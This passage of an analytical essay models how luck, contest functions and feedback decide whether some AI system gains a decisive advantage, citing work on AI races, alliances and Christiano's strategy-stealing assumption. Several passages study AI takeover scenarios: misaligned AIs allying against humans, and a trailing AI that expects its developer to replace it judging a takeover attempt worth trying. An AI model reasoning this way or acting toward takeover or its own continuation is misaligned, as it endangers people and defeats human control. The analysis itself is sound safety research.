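where Δ is its advantage in computing power, research and wealth, and u is technological uncertainty. (The paper writes u as σ, but it has nothing to do with volatility.) As u approaches zero, the smallest advantage wins for certain. If Δ is the log-ratio, u is simply 1/m, so the paper's two example values, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to m = 10 and m = 5. A lead of 55 to 45 then wins 88% or 73% of the time.

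The same formula shows the incentive to cut corners. If one of two equal states pauses for safety while the other carries on and accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, the one that carries on wins 82% of the time at u = 0.1 and 68% at u = 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe u as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formula doesn't capture that, because one of the two states always wins.

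It also matters whether Δ is a ratio or a difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention both as ways to model a war between AIs. Suppose 55 units against 45 gives A a 73% chance under either version, and then both systems grow tenfold. Under the ratio version A's chance is still 73%, because the ratio is unchanged. Under the difference version it is over 99.9%, because the gap has grown from 10 units to 100. With ordinary compounding, the difference version would make a constant percentage lead decisive once both systems had grown enough.

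Nobody knows which version fits AI systems, or what m would be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't specify the numbers. Roussel and colleagues chose theirs as illustrations, for a race to build something, not a war. There is also no record of wars between AI systems from which to estimate the numbers.

### Why a narrow lead may not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. They think a decisive advantage may require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas people who want their country to race often assume that at some level, a lead of one level will be enough. They cite Ding and Dafoe (2023) as a possible example of their view, since that paper judged from the history of earlier technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On that view, military strength depends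 mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt that AI could soon build them fast enough.

Such a large gap is also hard to build because competitors can steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 means withstanding the best-equipped state hackers, most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly builds a better one, could open a huge gap anyway. They reply that such an explosion would raise the risk of humans losing control, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a state not to race, but it doesn't rule out the AI itself holding the advantage.

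Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if military capability rises extremely fast and the leader can stop its rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons. If capability rises gradually, rivals can build their own systems and keep up. The threat of retaliation can deter even a country that would win a war. They write that the United States might win an all-out war with China, but it isn't willing to lose a major city in the process.

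Preventing retaliation takes far more reliability than winning a war. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads and the attacker can disable each with 99% reliability, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is only 37%, and it rises to 90% if the reliability is 99.9%. An AI acting for itself might care less about losing cities than a government does, but it would still need power stations and chip factories.

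Rivals may also act before the leader is ready to take over. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centers early, by hacking them or by using conventional or even small nuclear weapons. It has less reason to do so if it thinks it can win the race itself. So a leader is in the most danger when its lead is large enough to alarm rivals but too small to protect it.

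### When a modest edge is enough

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race between attack and defense, the outcome depends only on time. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than its rival's lag and defense combined. If defense takes longer than attack, the leader wins no matter how short the lag is. With a lag of 60 days, an attack of about 6 days and a defense of about 3, the leader is almost certain to win. With a lag of 15 days and an attack of 30 days, its chance is about 0.3%.

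Attack may well be faster than defense in cyberspace, at least when neither side has invested much. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only 1%. With enough investment, defense may gain the advantage, because a defender that finds and fixes every flaw is safe.

The leads seen so far, about two months, could be enough for some attacks. If the most capable AI could prepare a decisive hack in three weeks, a two-month lead would be enough no matter how quickly its rival could prepare a defense. If the attack required a year of building drones, the lead would be enough only if the rival needed at least about ten months to prepare a defense. If AI progress became ten times faster, the same gap in capability would last only about six days, while building drones might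 not speed up as much.

The timing model leaves out how much stronger the leader is when it attacks, which could matter, as an example from Bostrom quoted by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shows. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, after which it mostly improves itself, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover point, which Bostrom concludes gives it a decisive strategic advantage. A contest function would give the leader a much larger advantage in this case than if progress were steady, while the timing model gives it no more.

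The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* claims that in a world with several highly capable AIs, the first to act without restraint "probably wins", and that the danger grows with the number of AIs. It doesn't estimate any probabilities, but a simple example shows what happens when an attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose that each year, A has a 12% chance of a decisive success and B has a 10% chance, and failed attempts have no consequences. Within ten years, there is a 90% chance that one of them has won. If one has, the chance that it is A is only about 55%. Repeated attempts make a takeover likely, but the leader's odds against its rival stay close to 12 to 10, the ratio of their yearly chances.

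A fast attack can therefore make a small lead decisive, but only if the leader really is first and the attack works reliably. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model assumes both. Its two AIs each know which one is ahead, and an attack always succeeds if the defense isn't ready.

### Alliances against the leader

When there are three or more AIs, the weaker ones can form an alliance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't model alliances, but we can use a contest function to estimate how much they would matter. Suppose three AIs have 40%, 35% and 25% of all resources, and two of them defeat the third before fighting each other. If m = 5 and no AI gains or loses resources along the way, their chances of being the last survivor are as follows.

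| First fight | Leader (40%) | Second (35%) | Third (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third against leader | 12% | 75% | 14% |
| Leader and third against second | 87% | 4% | 8% |
| Leader and second against third | 66% | 34% | under 1% |

The second and third AIs both do best by joining forces against the leader, which then has the worst odds of the three. Making advantages more decisive lowers the leader's odds further. At m = 20, the leader would beat the second AI alone 94% of the time, but would beat both together only about 0.03% of the time. As with trade blocs, the outcome depends on whether the leader has more than half of all resources.

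An alliance needs time to form, though, so rivals would have no chance to respond together to an attack that takes a few weeks to prepare and looks like ordinary activity. Combining resources also doesn't help in every kind of conflict. If one hacking method works against every AI, adding more AIs to the alliance doesn't protect it.

If rivals have different weaknesses, having more of them makes a takeover harder, even if they aren't allied. If the leader has an independent 80% chance of disabling each rival, its chance of disabling all of them is 64% with two rivals and 33% with five. If they all share the same weakness, the chance stays at 80% however many there are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a leader with more rivals has to divide its resources among more attacks, and that more parties could punish it if it failed.

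The punishment for a failed attack affects whether an attack is worth trying. Suppose the leader values total victory at 100 and peace at 50. If a failed attack leaves it with 40, it should attack if its chance of success is above about 17%. If a failed attack leaves it with nothing, it should attack only if its chance is above 50%. So an alliance can deter an attack by threatening to cut off trade with any AI that tries one and fails.

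An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack, because a rival might strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain about one another's strength.

### Dividing resources instead of fighting

AIs might also avoid the risk of a fight by agreeing to share resources. The Forethought essay *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calls an AI risk-averse if each additional unit of resources is worth less to it than the one before. Such an AI might prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose A and B compete for 100 units of resources, A has a 73% chance of winning, and the loser gets nothing. If A is risk-averse, it would accept a guaranteed share slightly smaller than 73 units instead of competing.

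For example, suppose each AI values an amount of resources at the square root of that amount. The fight is then worth as much to A as 54 units for certain, and as much to B as 7. Both would do better with any division that gives A more than 54 units and B more than 7. Dividing the resources according to the odds, with 73 for A and 27 for B, easily meets both conditions. The outcome then no longer depends on luck in the fight, and each AI has a large share instead of one winning everything.

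If the AIs are risk-neutral, so that they value every unit equally, A can expect 73 units from fighting and B 27, and sharing gains them nothing unless fighting destroys some of the units. If a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, both could gain by avoiding it and dividing the 20 units saved. But an AI might care mostly about getting nearly everything. If each AI values an amount at its square and war destroys nothing, A needs at least 86 units to accept a deal and B at least 52, so no division of the 100 units can satisfy both.

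It isn't clear which of these describes future AIs. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, and suggests that companies first measure how risk-averse their current models are. It also shows that an AI could be nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small and still very cautious when they are large. In one example, an AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, but would prefer a 51% chance of about $4 million to a 50% chance of ruling the universe.

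AIs have more to gain from an agreement made early, when much of the outcome still depends on luck. Two equal rivals might both prefer half of everything to an even chance of everything or nothing. But if one of them then becomes ten times as large, its chance of winning a fight at m = 5 is about 99.999%, and it no longer has any selfish reason to keep the deal. So an early deal has to bind the eventual winner even after that AI is strong enough to break the deal.

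### Broken promises and hidden strength

The political scientist James Fearon identified two reasons why rational opponents may fight even when a deal would be better for both. They may be unable to trust each other to keep it, or they may hide their strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both apply to AIs. If the weaker AI hands over some of its resources to avoid an attack, the stronger one still gains by attacking afterwards, and now has more resources to do it with. They make an exception for AIs designed to tell the truth and keep their bargains. They also think the stronger AI might keep a deal if it had much to gain from trade.

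The AI with the better chance of winning needs more trust to accept a deal. No share is worth more to A than total victory, so if a broken deal would leave A with nothing, A should accept only if it thinks B is more than 73% likely to keep its word. B needs to be only 27% sure that A will keep its word. As A's lead grows, its chance of winning rises and it needs even more trust in B, although B is more likely to be cheated because A could simply take B's resources.

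Hidden strength can also prevent a deal that both sides would keep. Suppose each AI has secret weapons, so that A believes its chance of winning is 90% and B believes its own is 50%. With the square-root values, A won't accept less than 81 units and B won't accept less than 25. These add up to 106 units, but there are only 100 to divide, so they fight even though both are risk-averse. Each could reveal its weapons, but its rival may then learn to counter them, and each has reason to exaggerate. Keeping AIs uncertain about one another's strength may therefore make attacks less likely but peaceful deals harder to reach.

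The parties could enforce a deal by building a new AI that acts for all of them and handing everything over to it, as the three AIs do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests giving the new AI a weighted sum of the parties' values. The AIs would have to state their own goals precisely and check that the new AI has them. The post assumes that superintelligent AIs could do this, but concedes that one of them might try to sabotage the new AI in its own favor.

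The split of resources can also differ from the weights the new AI gives to A's and B's goals. Suppose it gives A's goals a weight of 73% and B's a weight of 27%, and both AIs are risk-neutral. Every unit then counts for more if it goes to A's goals, so the new AI spends all 100 units on them. If each AI's value instead grows with the square root of the resources spent on its goals, A's goals get 88 units and B's get 12. To get a 73 to 27 split, the parties would have to specify shares of resources instead of weights on their values.

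### Deals that leave humans out

A split based on each party's odds of winning a fight gives nothing to a party that is certain to lose. If humans could not win a fight against AIs, they would get no share unless some AI wanted them to have one, as the AI serving the United States does in the 2026 scenario.

The same forum post argues that AIs with different goals would probably ally against humans even if they disliked each other. AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with humans, and humans couldn't check whether an AI had the values it claimed. Each party added to the alliance would also leave less for the others. The post compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers are enemies, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, so they find out about its offers and make each other better ones.

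A reader objected that AIs with partly human values would have a natural reason to ally with humanity, and that the others would form a rival alliance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think humans could have some influence within a coalition, as small states do in international alliances. Both replies hold only if at least some of the powerful AIs care about humans or need them.

Humans might also be able to pay AIs to cooperate. In the main example in *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks humans are 51% likely to pay what they promise. It is so risk-averse that an offer of about $394 would make it cooperate. Rival AIs could offer such an AI a whole galaxy, but it would value that hardly more than $1,000. It would choose whichever side was more likely to pay, so humans with a long record of keeping their promises could win its cooperation even against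 much richer rivals. According to the essay, though, this wouldn't work on an AI that was almost certain to succeed in a takeover, because it would have to be even more certain that humans would pay.

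## What would a lucky winner be like, and whose goals would it have?

Even when luck decides a contest, some systems are more likely to win than others. Systems that take large risks more often end up at either the very top or the very bottom.

Suppose two systems have the same median growth, but one is steady, with a volatility σ of 0.3, and the other is volatile, with a σ of 0.6. The steady system has about a 0.04% chance of finishing a year 2.7 times as large as the median, because that takes a result 3.3 standard deviations above typical. The volatile system needs a result only 1.7 standard deviations above typical, so its chance is 4.8%, more than a hundred times higher. If one volatile system competes with nine steady ones, it finishes the year in first place 24% of the time and in last place equally often. If five of the ten are volatile, one of those five finishes first 78% of the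 time.

Assuming equal medians favors the bold system a little, because it gives that system higher average growth. If the averages were equal instead, the bold system's median growth would be 0.135 a year lower, though it would still have a 2.9% chance of finishing with at least 2.7 times the steady system's median. The lower median growth adds up over time. In a contest between just these two, the bold system would be ahead 42% of the time after one year but only 16% after 25 years. Bold systems therefore have the advantage in short contests with many entrants but lose it to steady ones in long contests with few.

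### What a spectacular success reveals

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. This depends on whether skill alone could have produced their results or whether they also needed luck.

Suppose half of all AI systems are skilled and steady, with a growth edge of 0.2 and σ = 0.3, and the other half are bold, with no edge and σ = 0.6. They all start at the same size. A system that ends the year 1.35 times as large as a typical bold one has a 68% chance of being skilled. If it ends 2.7 times as large, the chance is 19%. So in this example a very successful system is probably bold, even though moderate success is evidence of skill.

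The same goes for the people who back a winner. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) finds that someone who correctly predicted an extreme success may be a worse forecaster than average. Repeated rounds of elimination don't reliably fix this problem. In the model in *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens), the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

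*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) shows how bold bets can produce the largest fortunes when nobody is better informed than anyone else. In the model, everyone has the same income and bets on a public signal, such as whether an influential journalist will write an optimistic article. Each person's wealth is then multiplied by the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability implied by market prices. Someone who was 90% sure of an outcome that the market put at 50% ends up with 1.8 times their wealth if it happens and 0.2 times if it doesn't.

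If the market was right, this person's average wealth stays the same, but a run of such bets ruins most people who make them. After ten bets, someone who won five has 0.6% of their starting wealth. One person in 1,024 wins all ten and has 357 times their starting wealth. In Bouchaud and Farmer's simulation of a million people over 300 years, the median person ends up with 39% of the value of a lifetime's income, while the threshold for the richest 0.1% is about 50 times the value of a lifetime's income.

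When market prices are accurate, anyone who persistently disagrees with them loses everything in the long run. But people in the model die after 50 years on average, and newcomers with fresh opinions replace them. Those with accurate beliefs die before accuracy has made them rich, so the richest people at any time are those whose bold bets happened to succeed. An AI contest that ends within a few years could also favor lucky risk-takers, because reckless projects might not have had time to fail.

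Deliberate choices can make early luck last even longer. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) studies an organization that wants to pick the more able of two competitors from rough measurements. Even if the noise in those measurements is much larger than the difference in ability, the organization's best policy is to favor whoever did well early. An investor or government that sensibly moves chips and money to the project with the best results would do the same, and so would sometimes strengthen a project that had only gambled and won.

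### Why systems that are behind take risks

So far each system's volatility has been fixed, but a system can also choose how much to gamble. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models two rivals who can each affect how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not which way it tends to move. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play it safe when far enough ahead.

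The two volatilities above show why. Suppose a system is about a third of its rival's size (a log-ratio of −1), the rival grows exactly as expected, and all that matters is who is ahead at the end of the year. The laggard has a 0.04% chance of finishing ahead if it plays safe and a 4.8% chance if it gambles. If instead the laggard grows as expected and the leader gambles, the leader's chance of staying ahead falls from 99.96% to 95.2%. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, adds that under a simple condition both rivals gamble while neither is far ahead, and a dominant player then emerges quickly.

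A laggard may gamble even when the gamble is worse on average than playing safe. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two competitors that pay a running cost to stay in a contest. The contest ends at a random moment, and whoever is ahead then takes the whole prize. Each can advance at a steady rate or make a risky move. The one behind always makes the risky move, however poor its average return, until it falls so far behind that it drops out. In the example, a gamble that cut the laggard's median growth by 0.3 would still give it a 1.5% chance of coming out ahead, about 35 times its chance if it played safe. If the risky move is slightly better on average than the safe one, the leader also uses it when its rival is close to giving up, to push the rival out.

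The larger the prize, the further behind a competitor can fall before it gives up, and this distance has no upper limit. An AI competing for control of the world might therefore keep gambling from very far behind.

The laggard may also choose a worse path just because it is different. If it copies the leader's approach, the two succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. Suppose the leader bets on a research method with a 60% chance of working, and the alternative has an independent 30% chance. A laggard that needs one success the leader doesn't have can catch up only by using the alternative. It then catches up 12% of the time, when the alternative works and the leader's method fails. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) finds that this choice makes the leader's advantage grow on average, because the laggard gives up expected progress to be different.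 If the laggard does win, it wins with the method that looked less promising.

The first AI to attempt a takeover could be one that is losing, with poor odds of success. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of becoming dominant if it keeps competing and a 10% chance of success if it attempts a takeover now. If its developer will replace it after either kind of defeat, it does better to attempt the takeover. A leader with a 60% chance of dominance does better to wait.

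Even if each trailing AI is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does can be high, as with repeated attacks. If eight trailing AIs each have an independent 10% chance, there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds, so an AI that was never close to first place could win. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because one failure would put everyone on guard.

How much the loser would keep matters a great deal. If a peaceful defeat left the trailing AI with something worth 20% of victory, continuing to compete would be worth about 22% of victory to it, more than twice as much as the takeover attempt.

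### Safety in a close race

A project can also put everyone else at risk by neglecting safety. The best-known model of this comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each rival, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

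Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(e·n) or 1 if that is lower, and each is equally likely to win.
- If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety, and the strongest team wins.
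- If everybody knows everything, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e (again at most 1).

The table gives the probability of a disaster in some examples.

| Teams, μ, enmity | No team knows anything | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
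| 5 teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, competition makes all the teams less careful. When teams know their own capabilities, the strongest team wins, not necessarily the most careless one. In the middle column, the winner is the safest team. The danger is greatest when the top two teams are close together, as the leading AI companies have mostly appeared to be since 2024.

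Luck can let a weaker, less cautious team win. Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know only their own capabilities, 1.6 and 0.8. They choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.4, and the stronger team wins. If a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to the gap between their scores, and the teams don't adjust their choices, the weaker team wins 21% of the time. When it does, the risk of a disaster is 60% instead of 20%.

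Careless teams also win more often if teams differ in their safety habits. Suppose one team always takes full precautions, the other always takes half, and both draw their capabilities from the same range. The careless team wins 72% of the time if μ = 2, but only 55% if μ = 10, because differences in capability then matter more than the advantage it gets from skipping precautions.

In a short contest where luck plays a large part, small differences in growth have little effect on who wins, so being slow and careful is less of a disadvantage. But luck also gives an advantage to projects that gamble. Which effect is larger depends on whether cutting corners mainly speeds a project up or mainly makes its results more variable.

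In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't respond to what its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms watch each other as they advance, with a growing risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Beyond a certain point, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh mention that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did.

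If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. Both may keep racing until disaster strikes if the news takes long enough to arrive, or if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop. Both firms advance at the same speed, so the one that stops last has the more advanced technology. A firm that never stops would therefore end up ahead, unless a disaster came first.

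The two models concern different kinds of information. In the first, knowing how capable a rival is increases the danger in most cases, while in the second, knowing whether a rival has stopped usually reduces it. The latter can still increase the danger when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

### Ninety-nine to one

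The winner's goals matter at least as much as its methods. An aligned AI pursues what the people it serves want, and a misaligned AI pursues something else. If misaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans with aligned AIs control 99%, humans might hope to end up with about 99% of the future. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) presents an argument for this, credited to Jessica Taylor. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the misaligned AIs and equally good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the misaligned AIs, so the humans together should expect 99%.

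The argument requires that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount of influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a type of proof in game theory. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later what to use it for. The humans' own AIs would use the same kind of planning to find equally good strategies, so the humans don't need to spy on the AI.

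The symmetry still holds with chance and feedback, but its implications change. In the Pólya urn at β = 1, a misaligned AI that starts with one unit against 99 keeps an expected share of 1%. It typically ends up with about 0.7%, and has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 5%.

When β is above 1, one system ends up with a monopoly. If 100 systems, one of them misaligned, start with one unit each and compete separately, the misaligned one has a 1% chance of winning. The next table compares several cases.

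| Contest | Misaligned AI's expected final share | Chance that it takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, 1 unit against 99 | 1% | none |
| β = 2, 1 unit against 99 separate systems with 1 each | 1% | 1% |
| β = 2, 2 units against 98 separate systems with 1 each | about 14% | about 14% |
| β = 2, 1 unit against a single pool of 99 | under one in a trillion | under one in a trillion |

Humans have the same expected share in the first two rows, but in the first they are nearly certain to keep almost everything, while in the second they have a 1% chance of losing everything. Anyone who values each part of the future equally would be indifferent between the two, but most people would probably consider the second much worse.

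The expected share also doesn't show how influence is divided among humans. In the other 99% of cases in the second row, one human group takes everything and the other 98 get nothing, which Christiano's calculation treats as a complete success. He suggests that humans could hold lotteries to concentrate their influence, but only after agreeing on how the winner should use it. In the urn model, chance also picks one winner, but the groups have made no such agreement.

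The third row shows how sensitive the 1% is to a head start. If the misaligned AI starts with twice the resources of any single rival, which is still only 2% of the total, its chance of winning is about 14%, or about 16 times each rival's chance of about 0.9%. In the fourth row, the 99 groups pool their resources and act as one system. Feedback then works in their favor, and the misaligned AI has practically no chance of even growing tenfold.

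Pooling also helps when growth is ordinary compounding with random shocks. At σ = 0.5, a hundred separate systems need about 37 years before one begins to dominate, and there is a 1% chance that it is the misaligned one. If the other 99 share their gains equally every year, their total grows steadily at the average rate, while the misaligned AI typically grows more slowly because of its volatility. After 37 years, its typical share is about 0.01%, and its chance of holding more than half of everything is about 0.1%.

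A misaligned AI that takes more risks than its rivals also has better odds. If it has a volatility of 0.6 and the other 99 systems have 0.3, it has an 11% chance of being the largest after a year, even though its median growth is the same. Under strong feedback, that lead could be enough to win. The human groups could even the odds by taking as much risk, but they might reasonably refuse.

### How the assumption can fail

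Christiano lists eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption might fail, and gives his view of each.

| Possible failure | His view |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI but can't align it | The most important failure |
| Later generations have different values | Much less worrying, since they may also be wiser |
| Institutions pursue agendas of their own | A real problem, but institutions are weaker than people for now |
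| Humans need to stay alive, so an AI can threaten them with a plague | Machines depend on infrastructure too; as a last resort, people could be stored and revived |
| An attacker manipulates the person whose wishes an AI follows | People could cut themselves off from risky contact, but might not want to |
| Some values are easier to spread by persuasion | Matters more than the previous point, because it applies before AI is powerful |
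| A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an equal share | No strong view; it could be a big deal |
| Reckless actors use strategies that risk catastrophe | Not a big problem, since deliberate extinction is easier than accidental |
| AIs with simple goals cooperate more easily | Humans can divide gains, vote or hold lotteries |
| Our world may be a simulation | Strange, but doesn't clearly break the assumption |
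| Humans also care about things other than long-run influence | Gives AI a one-time advantage, which a majority could take back through taxes |

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to use as a starting point for thinking about what could go wrong.

His view on the last row depends on the strength of feedback. In his example, humans spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the future, while the AI spends everything. With ordinary compounding, the AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. But at β = 2, the AI effectively starts ten times as large as each of the 99 human groups, and if the groups compete separately, the AI wins more than 99% of the time. If the groups pool even the tenth they spend on the future, they start almost ten times as large as the AI and are practically certain to win.

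The bold AI in the earlier example endangers only itself. It has better odds of winning than its rivals only because it accepts a high chance of ending up with very little. An AI that cares only about winning outright would have no reason to mind this, whereas humans making the same bet would be risking their own lives and comforts. The entry on recklessness covers the risk of extinction.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai doubts that AIs that defer to humans could match an AI that plans for itself. Christiano answers that if the user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful, an aligned AI would do better to gather those too. Wei Dai objects that knowing this may not help, just as a chess player facing a superhuman AI may know that the opponent is getting better positions but be unable to stop it without handing every move to another AI that plays only to win.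 Lukas Finnveden points out that small groups have less reason to help prevent shared disasters, although they benefit from prevention as much as everyone else. A minority could therefore grow at the majority's expense by leaving safety work to others.

Christiano's strongest defense of the 99% is that a large human majority could stop a misaligned minority from doing harm, which doesn't involve matching strategies. The urn has the same practical lesson, because the humans' safety there depends on acting as one.

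But another commenter, Rohin Shah, is unsure how the world would get to a point where aligned actors hold 99%. He worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, and he would expect misaligned AIs to get most of the resources in those cases. If 60 of 100 equal systems were misaligned and all 100 competed separately under strong feedback, there would be a 60% chance that a misaligned system took everything. If those 60 formed an alliance first, pooling would favor them instead, and the 40 aligned systems would have almost no chance.

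## How does including chance change forecasts of a decisive advantage?

Most forecasts of a decisive advantage estimate only whether any AI system will gain one, but whose goals prevail depends on which system does. Chance can make it likely that some system will become dominant while leaving it almost random which one does.

### One contest under three catch-up rates

Suppose two identical systems start at the same size, each with σ = 0.5. How likely is one to be at least ten times as large as the other after five years? This example treats a tenfold gap as a decisive advantage, although size alone may not be enough to take over.

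In the model with a catch-up rate κ, the log-ratio R follows a bell curve centered on zero. Its standard deviation after t years is

σ·√((1 − e^(−2κt)) / κ)

which becomes σ√(2t) when κ is zero. The table applies this to three catch-up rates. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real AI projects.

| What gaps do by themselves | Typical gap after 5 years | Chance of a tenfold gap | Same model without noise |
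|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every 1.4 years (κ = 0.5) | 1.6-fold | 0.1% | 0% |
| Stay the same (κ = 0) | 2.9-fold | 15% | 0% |
| Double every 1.4 years (κ = −0.5) | 330-fold | 79% | 0% |

Without noise, two systems that start out equal stay equal, so the last column is zero even where any small difference would grow rapidly. Once noise is included, the forecast depends almost entirely on κ.

Including chance also makes the date of a decisive advantage uncertain. When gaps double every 1.4 years, the chance of a tenfold gap is 1% after one year, 20% after two and 46% after three.

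If one system has a 10% head start and gaps again double every 1.4 years, a model without noise predicts that this system is certain to win. It would be 3.2 times as large as its rival after five years and ten times as large after 6.4 years. With noise, the chance that one system is ten times as large as the other after five years is still 79%, but the system with the head start is ahead in only 55% of cases. It has a tenfold lead in 45% of cases, and its rival has one in 34%.

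The noiseless model therefore predicts that no system will be dominant after five years, although one probably will be. It also treats the eventual winner as certain when the odds are nearly even.

### Adding a growth edge

If one system tends to grow faster, including chance can either raise or lower the forecast probability of dominance. The next table uses the same five years and σ = 0.5, with the systems starting out equal.

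| Edge and catch-up rate | Gap without noise | Chance of a tenfold gap | Better system ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, κ = 0.5 | 1.2-fold | 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.1, κ = 0 | 1.6-fold | 17% | 62% |
| 0.1, κ = −0.5 | 9.4-fold | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5, κ = 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 2% | 90% |
| 0.5, κ = 0 | 12-fold | 55% | 94% |
| 0.5, κ = −0.5 | 72,000-fold | 91% | 90% |

With an edge of 0.5 and no catching up, the noiseless model predicts a 12-fold gap, which makes a tenfold lead certain. Adding chance lowers the probability to 55%, because bad luck often holds the better system back. In general, chance raises the probability of a decisive advantage if the noiseless gap is below the threshold and lowers it if the gap is above, to just over 50% when the gap is only slightly above.

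An edge of 0.1 hardly changes the forecast of whether any system will dominate, and the better system ends up leading only about 60% of the time. An edge of 0.5 makes it much easier to predict which system will dominate. Even with that edge, the worse system ends up with a tenfold lead in 6% of contests when gaps widen by themselves.

### How much depends on σ

The real σ could be much lower or higher than 0.5, so the next table adds the volatility of the Dow Jones index (0.16) and a much more volatile contest. The last two columns give the chance that the favored system is ahead after five years when gaps double every 1.4 years.

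| σ | Tenfold gap, κ = 0.5 | Tenfold gap, κ = 0 | Tenfold gap, κ = −0.5 | 10% head start ahead | Edge of 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 0% | about 0% | 40% | 66% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 15% | 79% | 55% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 47% | 89% | 53% | 74% |

The forecast depends heavily on volatility (σ) where gaps between systems close or stay the same, and less where they widen. Even at the volatility of a stock index, two identical systems have a 40% chance of ending up with a tenfold gap between them, and a system with a 10% head start loses a third of the time. A system that grows much faster than its rival still almost always wins at that volatility.

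### What an early lead says about quality

Observers usually don't know which system has the growth edge, and may try to infer it from which one is ahead. Suppose two systems start level, one has a growth edge of 0.5 a year, and either is equally likely to be the faster one. Suppose also that σ is again 0.5 and gaps don't change by themselves. After one year, the system that is ahead has a 76% chance of being the faster one. If the edge is 0.1, the chance is only 56%.

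This assumes that one of them really is faster. If there was a 50% chance at the outset that they were identical, seeing one ahead doesn't change that chance, because identical systems rarely tie either. The leader then has a 38% chance of being the faster system and a 12% chance of being the slower one.

The size of a lead is more informative. With ordinary compounding, the odds that the leader is the faster system are the ratio of its size to its rival's, raised to the power d/σ², however long the lead took to build. If the edge d is 0.5, the power is 2, so a twofold lead gives odds of 4 to 1 and a tenfold lead gives 100 to 1. If d is 0.1, the power is 0.4, and even a tenfold lead gives odds of only 2.5 to 1, or a 72% chance.

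The median lead just after a record on Epoch's index is 2.8 points, which corresponds very roughly to 1.5 times the effective computing power. By this formula, the leader would have a 70% chance of being the faster company if the edge is 0.5 and a 54% chance if it is 0.1.

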